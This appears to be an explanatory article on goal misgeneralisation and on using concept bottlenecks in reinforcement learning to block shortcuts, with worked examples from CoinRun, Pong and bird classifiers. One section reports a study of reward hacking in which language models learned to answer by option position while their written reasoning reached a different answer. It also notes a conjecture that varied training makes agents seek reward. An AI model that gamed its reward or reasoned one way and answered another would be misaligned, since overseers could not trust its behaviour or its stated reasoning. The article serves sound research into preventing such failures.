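# Concept-level supervision in reinforcement learning: how labelling an agent's internal concepts can reduce shortcuts and misaligned policies

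## Why an agent that earns reward can still learn the wrong behaviour

In concept-level supervision, people or programs label features of a reinforcement learning agent's situation, such as the height of a ball, and the agent learns to represent those features and choose its actions from them. Researchers study the method because it makes agents easier to inspect. They also study it as a possible remedy for a failure in which an agent can earn all the available reward in training and then do the wrong thing when its surroundings change.

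### States, actions and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward. At each time step, the agent faces a state, the current situation (in a video game, roughly what is on the screen), and takes an action, such as a jump. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

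"More reward" has to cover the whole run, since an action can pay off late. The usual measure is the expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

$R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and reaching state $s_{t+1}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than earlier reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, a coin worth 10 points that the agent reaches at step 200 adds about 8.2 to the return.

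Nothing in this formula refers to the feature that guided an action. Suppose that in every training level a coin stands against the end wall. A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the wall then take the same actions and earn the same return, and training on more levels of the same kind would not separate them. Which policy the agent learns often depends on which feature the network picks up more easily. The two policies earn different returns only in levels where the coin and the wall are apart.

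Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal ("reach the wall") is also optimal for the true goal ("reach the coin"). A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal does clearly worse on the true goal. Training on non-distinguishing levels never penalises an agent for pursuing the stand-in goal perfectly.

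A policy has learnt a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature, which is one that correlates with success in training but is not what the task is about. The wall is a spurious feature, and so is the opponent's paddle in the Atari game Pong, which an agent can follow instead of the ball.

### The CoinRun experiment

The coin and the wall come from CoinRun, a real platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could handle levels they had never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like.

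In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin, worth 10 points, was always next to the right-hand wall. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still cleared obstacles competently, but they generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

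In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incapable one.

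"Reach the wall" and "move right" both fit what the agents did, so the team made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it carried on through. The critic, a second part of the same agent that estimates how much return to expect from a state, had learned a different shortcut from the same reward. It gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

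In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment with their own scoring. Their agent, trained like the original ones, picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more often than a policy that involves no learning and just keeps moving right with random jumps (55.50%). The trained agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference. (The paper promotes a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, but this comparison does not involve it.) The coin may have had some influence in the original runs, since Langosco and colleagues found that agents with no experience of moved coins missed them somewhat less often than a policy that ignored coins would.

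Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

### Varying the training

Two levels in a hundred does not seem to be enough in every environment, so something more elaborate may still be needed. In a maze game from the same paper, the mouse had always found its cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and widened the region step by step. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

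Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the threshold in three small maze games by varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary random sampling of levels, the agents misgeneralised until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Arithmetic partly explains this. If the return on each level lies between 0 and 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, a policy that fails all of them but is perfect everywhere else loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, and if it can stop at any policy within $\alpha$ of the optimum, it can stop at the wrong one.

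An alternative is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the return the policy gets on a level and the best return any policy could get there. Levels that expose a wrong goal have high regret, so an automatic level-picker selects them repeatedly. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested worked when such levels had a 1% share, where random sampling failed. But regret is hard to estimate. In a game of keys and chests, the most flexible level-picker estimated the best possible return from the best return seen so far, and it did worse than random sampling. A level-picker that only replays earlier levels also can't help if none of them exposes the wrong goal. One that edits levels still can, provided its edits can move the cheese.

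All of this assumes that a person or program can vary the right thing. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when the wrong thing varies, using robots that learn by copying recorded demonstrations rather than by seeking reward. A robot arm was trained on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and the resulting policy followed the camera position and ignored the written instruction. When the researchers swapped the pairings, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised that to 75%. In a simulated version, they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task a viewpoint of its own, and success on new pairings fell to zero because the added viewpoints were additional spurious features. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes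 the same point about robot policies generally: more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

Designers may not foresee which aspect of training needs to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer test runs, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step runs fixed this, so the aspect that needed to vary was run length.

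It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger study on mazes with coloured shapes, with 108 agents in the main analysis, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams used convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. A designer who relied on only one of these papers might well vary the wrong feature.

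Timing also matters, because late corrective training has to work against what the agent has already learnt. Brown and Young trained most of their agents in two stages, first on one goal object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and if the two objects shared a feature, the agent learnt much less about what was new in the second object.

Language models show something similar. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems. Every reward was correct, but the right answer was always option A. On questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B then scored 0.31, compared with 0.82 without the biased training, and chose A 94% of the time. Some larger models resisted this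 bias. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored some of the affected models. But in two of three runs, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions from a general knowledge test. The test had only 50 questions, so the exact figure means little, but the bias had clearly persisted after the retraining.

More diverse training may also make an agent more likely to seek reward, meaning that it reasons about what will earn reward instead of about the task. This hypothesis comes from *Physics of RL*, a blog post built on a toy mathematical model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and a method of this kind could be used to test this. The hypothesis is still a conjecture, and the case for using varied training to reduce ordinary shortcuts does not depend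 on it.

### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

In CoinRun, the designers correctly rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but it ran past the coin when the coin was moved. If they had instead rewarded distance travelled to the right, the agent would also have run past a moved coin. The two agents would look the same on video, but only the second would be doing what it was rewarded for.

That second fault is a misspecified reward, where maximising the reward produces behaviour its designers did not want, even in training. In the Atari game Kangaroo, for example, an agent can score many points by punching monkeys and never rescue the young kangaroo, which is the aim of the game. Shah and colleagues give a clear example of the first fault. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they swapped in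 a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included those penalties.

Langosco and colleagues use the agent's score to distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well even though its designers are unhappy with its behaviour, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on the reward used to train it.

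The right repair depends on whether the agent has misgeneralised or the reward itself is wrong. Moving the coin during training corrects the misgeneralised agent because the reward moves with the coin. If the reward is for distance, moving the coin changes nothing, and more varied levels only make the agent better at running right. Both faults can also occur in one system. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that separate the goals, but they concede that in practice a reward function may be wrong in such corner cases.

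### Labelling concepts

Varied training relies on the reward alone and looks for situations in which the reward is enough to train the right behaviour. Another approach is to give the agent more information about each situation, and it may need only a little. Armstrong and colleagues had their algorithm study unlabelled images from the new CoinRun levels and propose two candidate goals. A person then chose between the goals by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is one result, from the company that owns the algorithm, but the person made only one choice about which feature mattered.

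Concept-level supervision supplies this kind of information systematically. A concept is a feature of the situation that a person can name and check, such as the horizontal distance from the character to the coin. A concept label is the correct value of that concept in a given state, for example "12 squares to the right". Labels may come from a person, a program with access to the game's internal data, or another model. The agent is then trained on these labels as well as on reward, so part of it must produce values that match the labels, and its actions must depend on those values.

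Reward is often a single number given at the end of a level, and any policy that reaches the rewarded outcome earns it. Imitation provides more information, a correct action for each recorded state, but "jump right" is the correct action both for a policy that heads for the coin and for one that heads for the wall. The robots that followed the camera position had learnt only from correct actions. A concept label records where the coin is, not which move is right, so someone who doesn't know how to play the level well can still check it.

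Correct concept values are not enough, so the definition also requires the agent's actions to depend on them. Mishra and colleagues found that their biased models often reached the correct number in their written reasoning but still answered by position, choosing option A. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened in about 66% of answers according to a second model acting as judge, and in 19% according to a stricter check that compared only final numbers.

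## How concept labels are built into a policy's training

The usual form of concept-level supervision comes from image classification, which involves no actions or rewards. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade knee arthritis from X-rays and to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. The networks first estimated features that a radiologist or birdwatcher would use, such as joint-space narrowing or wing colour, and then computed the answer from those estimates alone, whereas an ordinary network computes it directly from the pixels.

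The layer that holds the estimates is the concept bottleneck. In symbols, the answer is

$$\hat{y}=f(g(x))$$

where the concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept values and $f$ turns that list into an answer. It takes little work to convert an existing network. Koh and colleagues resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept (10 for the X-rays, 112 for the birds) and added a training penalty for units whose values differed from their labels. The network needs labels only during training, since afterwards it estimates the concepts itself. On X-rays the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On birds the error rate rose from 17.5% to between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on how the two parts were trained.

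### From classifier to policy

The same model becomes a policy when a state replaces the image and an action replaces the answer, giving $\pi(s)=f(g(s))$. The action selector $f$ can be a small network or, in some Atari agents, a decision tree. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues built policies of this kind for teams of robots playing tag (*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Grupen built them for agents that cooperate or compete in simulated games (*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, 2023).

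A classifier has a correct answer for every training image, whereas a policy has only reward to show which actions were good. Training therefore minimises a sum of two losses:

$$L=L_{RL}+\lambda L_C,\qquad L_C=\sum_i \ell_i(c_i,\hat{c}_i)$$

$L_{RL}$ is the loss of whichever reinforcement learning algorithm the designers use, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. $L_C$ is the sum of the errors $\ell_i$ between each label $c_i$ and the predicted value $\hat{c}_i$. For a continuous concept, such as a distance, the error is usually the squared difference. For a discrete concept, it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor assigned to the correct value.

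A predictor can be accurate on a rare concept without learning to detect it. If an opponent is within reach in one state out of a hundred, a predictor that always outputs "out of reach" is right 99% of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore used focal loss, which gives less weight to states that the predictor already gets right. A common form multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. At $p=0.9$ the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001, but at $p=0.1$ it falls from 2.30 to 1.87, so the hard states dominate training.

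The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept value relative to lost reward. When $\lambda$ is zero, the labels have no effect and the bottleneck units can hold anything that raises the agent's reward, including spurious features. A value that is too small is harder to notice, because the units still look roughly like concepts. Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model with $\lambda=0.01$ as a control, and its error went up slightly when they replaced its concept estimates with the true values. The same $\lambda$ worked well for the birds, so no setting is generally safe. The right value depends on the number of concepts and the scale of each loss.

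If $\lambda$ is very large, the task has almost no influence on the concept predictor. The predictor may then improve its estimate of a concept that hardly matters while it mispredicts one that the action depends on. Koh and colleagues treat training the predictor on labels alone as the limiting case, and this training produced the 24.3% error on birds. In a strict bottleneck, $L_C$ does not depend on the action selector, so even perfect labels and a very large $\lambda$ can't teach the agent which action to take.

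### One training step

In a platform game like CoinRun, the two concepts might be how many squares away the coin is and whether there is a pit directly ahead. Suppose the agent receives a frame of the game, and its concept predictor estimates a distance of 9.5 squares and an 80% chance of a pit. A program reads the game's internal data and supplies the labels, which are 12 squares and "yes". The action selector receives only the estimates, 9.5 and 0.8. It gives "jump right" a probability of 70%, and the agent jumps. The labels don't affect this choice, so the agent acts on its own estimates even when they are wrong.

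The game then returns a reward, here zero, and the next frame. The training program stores the frame, action and reward with the labels and the estimates, as Grupen's does. After many such steps, it updates the weights. For each stored action, it calculates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If the jump's advantage was positive, the update makes a jump more likely in similar states. The update changes the action selector and, through the bottleneck, the concept predictor, because different concept values might also have made the jump more likely.

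The concept loss changes only the predictor. The distance contributes $(12-9.5)^2=6.25$ to this loss and the pit contributes $-\ln 0.8\approx0.22$, so the distance counts for about 28 times as much only because it is measured in squares. Designers can avoid this imbalance by rescaling the concepts first.

The two losses can push the predictor's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the selector jumps more readily when the coin seems close. The reward then favours an estimate below 9.5, although the label is 12. This is one way concept values come to carry information beyond their meaning, known as leakage.

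### When to train which part

Joint training updates both parts at once, as in this example. One way to keep the reward from altering the concepts is to train the concept predictor first, on labelled states, and then freeze its weights while the action selector learns. Koh and colleagues call this sequential training. They also tried an independent version, in which $f$ learns from the true concept values and receives the predictor's estimates only when the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that $f$ is then never trained to handle the predictor's errors. The independent X-ray model did slightly worse than the others when it used its predicted concepts uncorrected, but better than them when all ten concepts were replaced with their true values.

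Freezing the concept predictor is riskier for a policy than for a classifier, because a policy's training data change as it improves. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a numbered row of states. An untrained agent wanders near the start, so labels collected then cover only the early states. A better policy goes further and reaches states the predictor had no labels for, and a frozen predictor can't learn them.

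LICORICE, which is mainly meant to reduce the number of labels needed, deals with this by alternating between training the concept predictor and training the action selector. The current policy plays, an annotator labels some of the states it visits, and the predictor trains on all the labels so far. Then the predictor is frozen, the selector trains with PPO, and the cycle repeats. In complex games, this could leave the selector stuck with behaviour it learned in the early rounds. In the last round, Ye and colleagues therefore train a new selector from scratch, with a penalty for straying far from the previous policy so that the agent keeps visiting states similar to those the annotator has labelled.

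Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks and found no dominant training schedule. They note that joint training can cause leakage and that sequential training can reduce it. Independent training usually reduces it further, but may need labels for both parts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that neither joint nor sequential training met the aims that Koh and colleagues had set for their models. However, more than 80% of the papers in the survey deal only with images, and most concern classification, where the training data do not depend on what the model does. In reinforcement learning, the states shift as the policy changes, which is a reason not to freeze the predictor early. This has to be weighed against the risk of leakage from joint training.

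### How much can bypass the concepts

All of this assumes that the action selector receives only concept values. Designers often relax that requirement, and the loosest arrangement makes concept prediction a side task. The network computes an internal representation $h$ of the state, and one branch uses it to predict concepts while another uses it to choose actions. *HiMaCon* (2025) uses this layout for robots that learn from demonstrations, with concepts discovered by an algorithm rather than labelled by people. Training the concept branch is meant to make $h$ encode the concepts, but nothing makes the action branch use them, so a side task meets only half of the definition of concept-level supervision.

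Side tasks do have advantages. Koh and colleagues' most accurate bird classifier used one, with an error of 16.2%. A side task can also tolerate bad labels better than a policy that takes the labels as input. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm on kitchen and table-top tasks, using a vision-language model to mark which pixels belonged to the target object. The marks were often wrong, and giving them directly to the policy passed the errors on. Training the policy's internal representation to reproduce the marks did better on four of the five tasks, though the method also rewarded exploration, so the side task may not account for all of the improvement. The only information the policy received directly from the predicted marks was whether the object was in view.

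A bottleneck with a residual is stricter. It computes the action as $f(g(s),r(s))$, where the residual $r(s)$ is an unlabelled channel beside the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues call this a soft concept policy and the version without a residual a hard one. In their smallest game, the soft policy had 9 concept units and 23 residual units, while the hard policy had only 13 concept units. The residual is meant to carry information that the concepts leave out, and the tag results show how much that can matter when the concept set is incomplete. But each extra residual unit also lets the policy depend less on the concepts.

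In a hard policy everything that affects the action has to pass through the concept values. This is the strongest of the constraints, although leakage can still weaken it. (Papers on image classification often use "hard" for something else, namely concept values rounded to 0 or 1.)

### Keeping the residual separate

A residual can simply copy the concepts. If one of its units also encodes the distance to the coin, the action selector can read the distance there and disregard the labelled value. Zabounidis and colleagues tried to prevent this in their tag policies with whitening, which transforms the bottleneck values so that no two of them are correlated. If $x$ is the list of concept and residual values for one state, the whitened list is

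$$x'=D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $x$ over a batch of states, and $D$ and $\Lambda$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix over that batch. From right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rotates the values to directions in which they are uncorrelated, divides by the standard deviation in each direction, and rotates back. The last rotation keeps each new value as close as possible to the one it came from, so the unit for coin distance still roughly tracks coin distance. Full whitening made training unstable, so the team used an approximation that works in repeated passes and stopped it early. Some correlation therefore remained.

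Even perfect whitening would not make the residual independent of the concepts, because correlation measures only linear relationships. Let $c$ be $+1$ when an opponent is within reach and $-1$ otherwise, each half of the time. Let one residual unit $u$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to something unrelated, such as which half of the field the agent is in, and let a second unit be $v=cu$. No two of these three values are correlated, so whitening leaves them unchanged. But $uv=cu^2=c$, so multiplying the two residual units recovers the concept exactly. A neural network can approximate this multiplication.

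Mutual information does detect such relationships. It measures how far the joint distribution of concepts and residual, $P_{CR}$, is from what it would be if the two were independent:

$$I(C;R)=D_{KL}(P_{CR}\,\|\,P_C\otimes P_R)$$

The mutual information between the concepts and the residual is zero only if the two are independent. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used mutual information in place of correlation to train agents with a residual. Exact mutual information is hard to compute in a large network, so training reduces an estimate of it, and some dependence can remain.

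The two methods give very different results in practice, at least for classifiers. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, gave bird classifiers the concept values of a different, randomly chosen image. A classifier that relies on its concepts should then fail, and the one without a residual did, with 2% accuracy. With an unrestricted residual, accuracy was still 75%. Whitening reduced it only to 60%, while minimising mutual information reduced it to 19%. With correct concept values, all the classifiers with a residual scored between 93% and 96%, so testing only with correct values would have almost entirely missed their reliance on the residual.

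### Overwriting a concept

Swapping concept values in this way is a form of intervention. Usually, someone overwrites a predicted value with the correct one while the agent is running, and the rest of the network uses the corrected value. In the platform game, a person who sees that the coin is 12 squares away replaces the predicted 9.5 with 12, and the action selector recalculates its probabilities. The weights stay the same and the predictor makes a new estimate at each frame, so a persistent error needs correcting at every step. Unlike in classification, a single intervention can change the rest of the run, because a corrected action leads to a different next state.

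Discrete concepts are harder to overwrite because many networks pass on a raw score for each concept instead of a probability, and no particular score means "yes". Koh and colleagues set "yes" to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training and "no" to the 5th. When they connected $f$ to probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without interventions rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Concepts that exclude each other, like the possible colours of a wing, have to be overwritten as a group, or the same wing may be labelled both entirely red and entirely black.

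A residual normally stays as it was, so after an intervention it may contradict the corrected concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the correction spread. Their classifier treats the scores of concepts and residual as draws from one joint normal distribution and learns how they vary together. When someone corrects all the concept scores to $z_c$, the expected residual becomes

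$$\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the original expected scores, $\Sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance between residual and concepts, and $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the covariance among the concepts. With one concept and one residual unit, both of variance 1 and with covariance 0.5, raising the concept score by 3 raises the expected residual score by 1.5.

This works only if the residual and the concepts are correlated, and whitening is designed to remove that correlation. Marcou and colleagues instead accept that the residual will carry some information about the concepts, and they try to keep it consistent. Separating the two seems safer for preventing shortcuts, because a residual that shares information with the concepts gives the policy another way to obtain it. But whitening separates them only partly, and Marcou and colleagues tested their method on images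 of birds and other animals, not on policies.

Interventions can also show what a policy relies on. Grupen replaces a concept value with an uninformative one, such as zero, and measures how much the return falls. If an agent scores just as well without its estimates of where its teammates are, it was not using those estimates to coordinate with them. A fall in return is weaker evidence than no change, because an unusual value may also disrupt the selector. How often a concept occurs is a poor guide to how much the policy depends on it. In *Prism* (2026), an agent for the board game Go won every game against the program GnuGo. When random legal moves replaced its choices under one concept, active in 15.4% of states, its win rate fell to 51.8%. Doing the same for its most frequent concept, active in 33% of states, lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points.

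An intervention changes a number inside the network and leaves the world as it was. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling can then make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not cure the arthritis. A labelled concept can also be a spurious feature. If the designers of a CoinRun agent include the distance to the end wall among its concepts, overwriting that distance may change the agent's actions as the label suggests, but the agent may still run past the coin.

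## Why concept supervision can block a shortcut, and the conditions it needs

In a policy with no residual, the action selector receives only concept values. Two states with the same concept values therefore produce the same choice of action, even if they differ in other ways:

$$g(s)=g(s')\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(s)=f(g(s))=f(g(s'))=\pi(s')$$

Suppose two CoinRun states differ only in the position of the end wall. If every concept has the same value in both states, the agent acts the same way in both. It doesn't need to be trained to ignore the wall, because no information about the wall's position reaches the action selector.

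For this to give a policy that relies on the right features, three conditions must hold:

- The spurious feature is not among the concepts, and the action selector can't work it out from them. In Pong, for example, a concept such as "distance between the two paddles" gives away the opponent's position.
- The concept predictor does not use the spurious feature to estimate other concepts.
- The remaining concepts contain enough information to do the task.

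Anyone can read the list of concepts to check whether it includes the wall. It is much harder to find out whether the predictor uses the wall to estimate something else, because that depends on what the network has learnt.

A concept set can also easily omit something the task needs. In Pong, the ball's height in one frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so a policy also needs its velocity. Knab and colleagues write the requirement as $y\perp x\mid c$, meaning that, given the concept values $c$, the input $x$ holds no further information about the output $y$. If the concepts don't meet this requirement, the policy either performs worse or comes to depend on leakage.

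### The ball and the paddle

Pong shows why an agent might prefer a spurious feature. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can learn to place their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

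The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the ball arrives in the upper or lower half of the screen equally often, and the agent earns a point whenever it moves to the correct half. Because of the flicker, the agent reads the ball's half correctly 95% of the time. The opponent's paddle is always visible and is in the same half as the ball 99% of the time. Over 1,000 balls, an agent that follows the ball scores 950 points on average, and one that follows the paddle scores 990.

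An agent could also use both the ball reading and the paddle. If their errors are independent, the two disagree on about 59 balls in 1,000, and the paddle is right on about 50 of those. The best policy therefore always follows the paddle when they disagree, and the ball reading adds nothing to its score. More training of the same kind would not change this. The reward is not at fault, since the agent receives it only for returning balls.

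If the designers exclude the opponent's paddle from the concepts, the best available score falls from 990 to 950. But if the paddle stops moving, an agent that follows it returns only half the balls, while one that follows the ball still returns 95%. If the paddle stands still for a fraction $q$ of play, the two agents return the same share of balls when $0.99(1-q)+0.5q=0.95$, which gives $q\approx0.08$. Excluding the paddle therefore leads to more returned balls if the paddle stands still for more than about 8% of play.

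The two agents would be hard to tell apart in an ordinary game. The agent that follows the ball moves to the same half as the opponent's paddle about 94% of the time, because the opponent follows the ball too. To see the difference, someone has to move the opponent's paddle without moving the ball.

### How the shortcut can move into the concept predictor

The concept predictor receives the whole picture, including the opponent's paddle, so the value called "ball height" may not come from the ball, as the example has assumed so far. On labelled frames of ordinary play, the predictor is right 95% of the time if it uses the ball and 99% of the time if it uses the paddle. With well-calibrated probabilities, its cross-entropy is about 0.20 for the ball and 0.06 for the paddle, so the concept loss favours the paddle, just as the reward did.

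| What the agent's move depends on | Balls returned while the opponent's paddle follows the ball | Balls returned while it stands still |
|---|---|---|
| The paddle, as one of the concepts | 99% | 50% |
| "Ball height", read from the ball | 95% | 95% |
| "Ball height", read from the paddle | 99% | 50% |

Removing the paddle from the list of concepts does not help in the last row. More labels from ordinary play wouldn't help either, and a test on more frames of ordinary play would give the wrong predictor the better score. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model that has learnt spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

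The labels must therefore include states where the ball and the paddle are in different halves. If the paddle is in a random half in 50% of the labelled frames, a predictor that reads the paddle is right only about 75% of the time, so reading the ball works better. Similarly, concept labels from CoinRun's original training levels alone would not protect the agent, because the coin always stands next to the end wall in those levels and a predictor can get every "distance to the coin" label right by measuring the distance to the wall.

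Designers who need such states anyway could train on them with reward, but labels have some advantages. A person can label a picture in which the paddle has been erased, without having to build a playable version of the game. Each label also corrects the estimate of height directly, which a reward does not. Concept supervision still requires varied data, but some of it is needed to train the concept predictor rather than the policy.

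Delfosse and colleagues largely avoid the problem in Pong because they take the positions of objects from the game's memory instead of estimating them from the screen. When they excluded the opponent's paddle, their agent could play without it, which supports the argument about the action selector. Evidence on predictors that work from pictures has to come from image classifiers.

### Birds on changed backgrounds

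Koh and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck keeps a bird classifier from relying on a spurious background. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using a different category of place for each species. For the test they shuffled the categories, so a species that had always appeared against the sky in training might now appear on a grassy plain.

An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%, although they had done slightly worse than the ordinary network on the original photographs. None of the 112 concepts describes the background, so the background could affect a bottleneck model's answer only through errors in the concept values.

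Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, for example, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training even though each species appears against only one kind. Black wings are therefore less closely tied to any one background than a species is.

The protection was only partial. The predictors got about 7% of concept values wrong, compared with just over 3% on the original photographs. Pasting may account for some of the increase, but the predictors probably also used the background. In the training data, the background identified the species, and all birds of a species had the same concept labels. A predictor could therefore have labelled black wings without error in training by memorising which places went with them. Learning what black wings look like is presumably easier than memorising dozens of places, but a network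 may not learn the easier rule, and the intended rule may not always be the easier one. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Where concept predictors look

A more direct check is to find out which parts of an image a concept predictor uses. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, point out that ordinary concept training does not tie a concept to a particular area of the image. For example, the label records that a bird's legs are yellow without recording where the legs are.

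*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output. The predictor for wing pattern used the whole bird, and the one for leg colour did not focus on the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that a model could predict a feature of a bird's bill without needing to see the bill. However, saliency maps are not fully reliable, and the first paper warns that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

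Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, instead blacked out parts of the birds in the pictures, one part at a time, and measured how far the concept predictions moved on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the relevant part moved a prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. With the tail hidden, a model still predicted the tail's colour, apparently from the head and body. In photographs of everyday objects the gap was larger (0.144 against 0.095) but still modest.

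Predicting a tail from a head works well as long as the two go together, which is why concept accuracy doesn't expose it. Raman and colleagues give a formula for how well it can work. Suppose there are $s$ clues among the other concepts, each present with probability at least $\beta$, and each implying the value of the target concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some predictor can estimate the target from those other concepts alone, with an error of at most

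$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With five clues, each present half the time and 98% reliable, the error is at most about 5%. This bound multiplies the chances that each clue is absent, which is valid only if the clues are independent. The more strongly concepts correlate, the less a predictor has to rely on the thing its concept names.

More varied combinations of concepts should therefore help, as Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) found in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* Each of their images showed three playing cards, with one concept per card. When the hands varied, saliency maps placed 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts on the correct card. For a network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30–40%, roughly what an even spread over three cards would give.

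They then used only six fixed hands. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the predictor could not learn which was which, and for most concepts the relevance no longer fell on the right card. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was an exception. Concept accuracy with the fixed hands was still 99.99%, slightly higher than with the varied ones. Results on chest X-rays, where a program had extracted the labels from written reports, were less clear. No concept there had more than about 40% of its relevance inside the area that radiologists had outlined.

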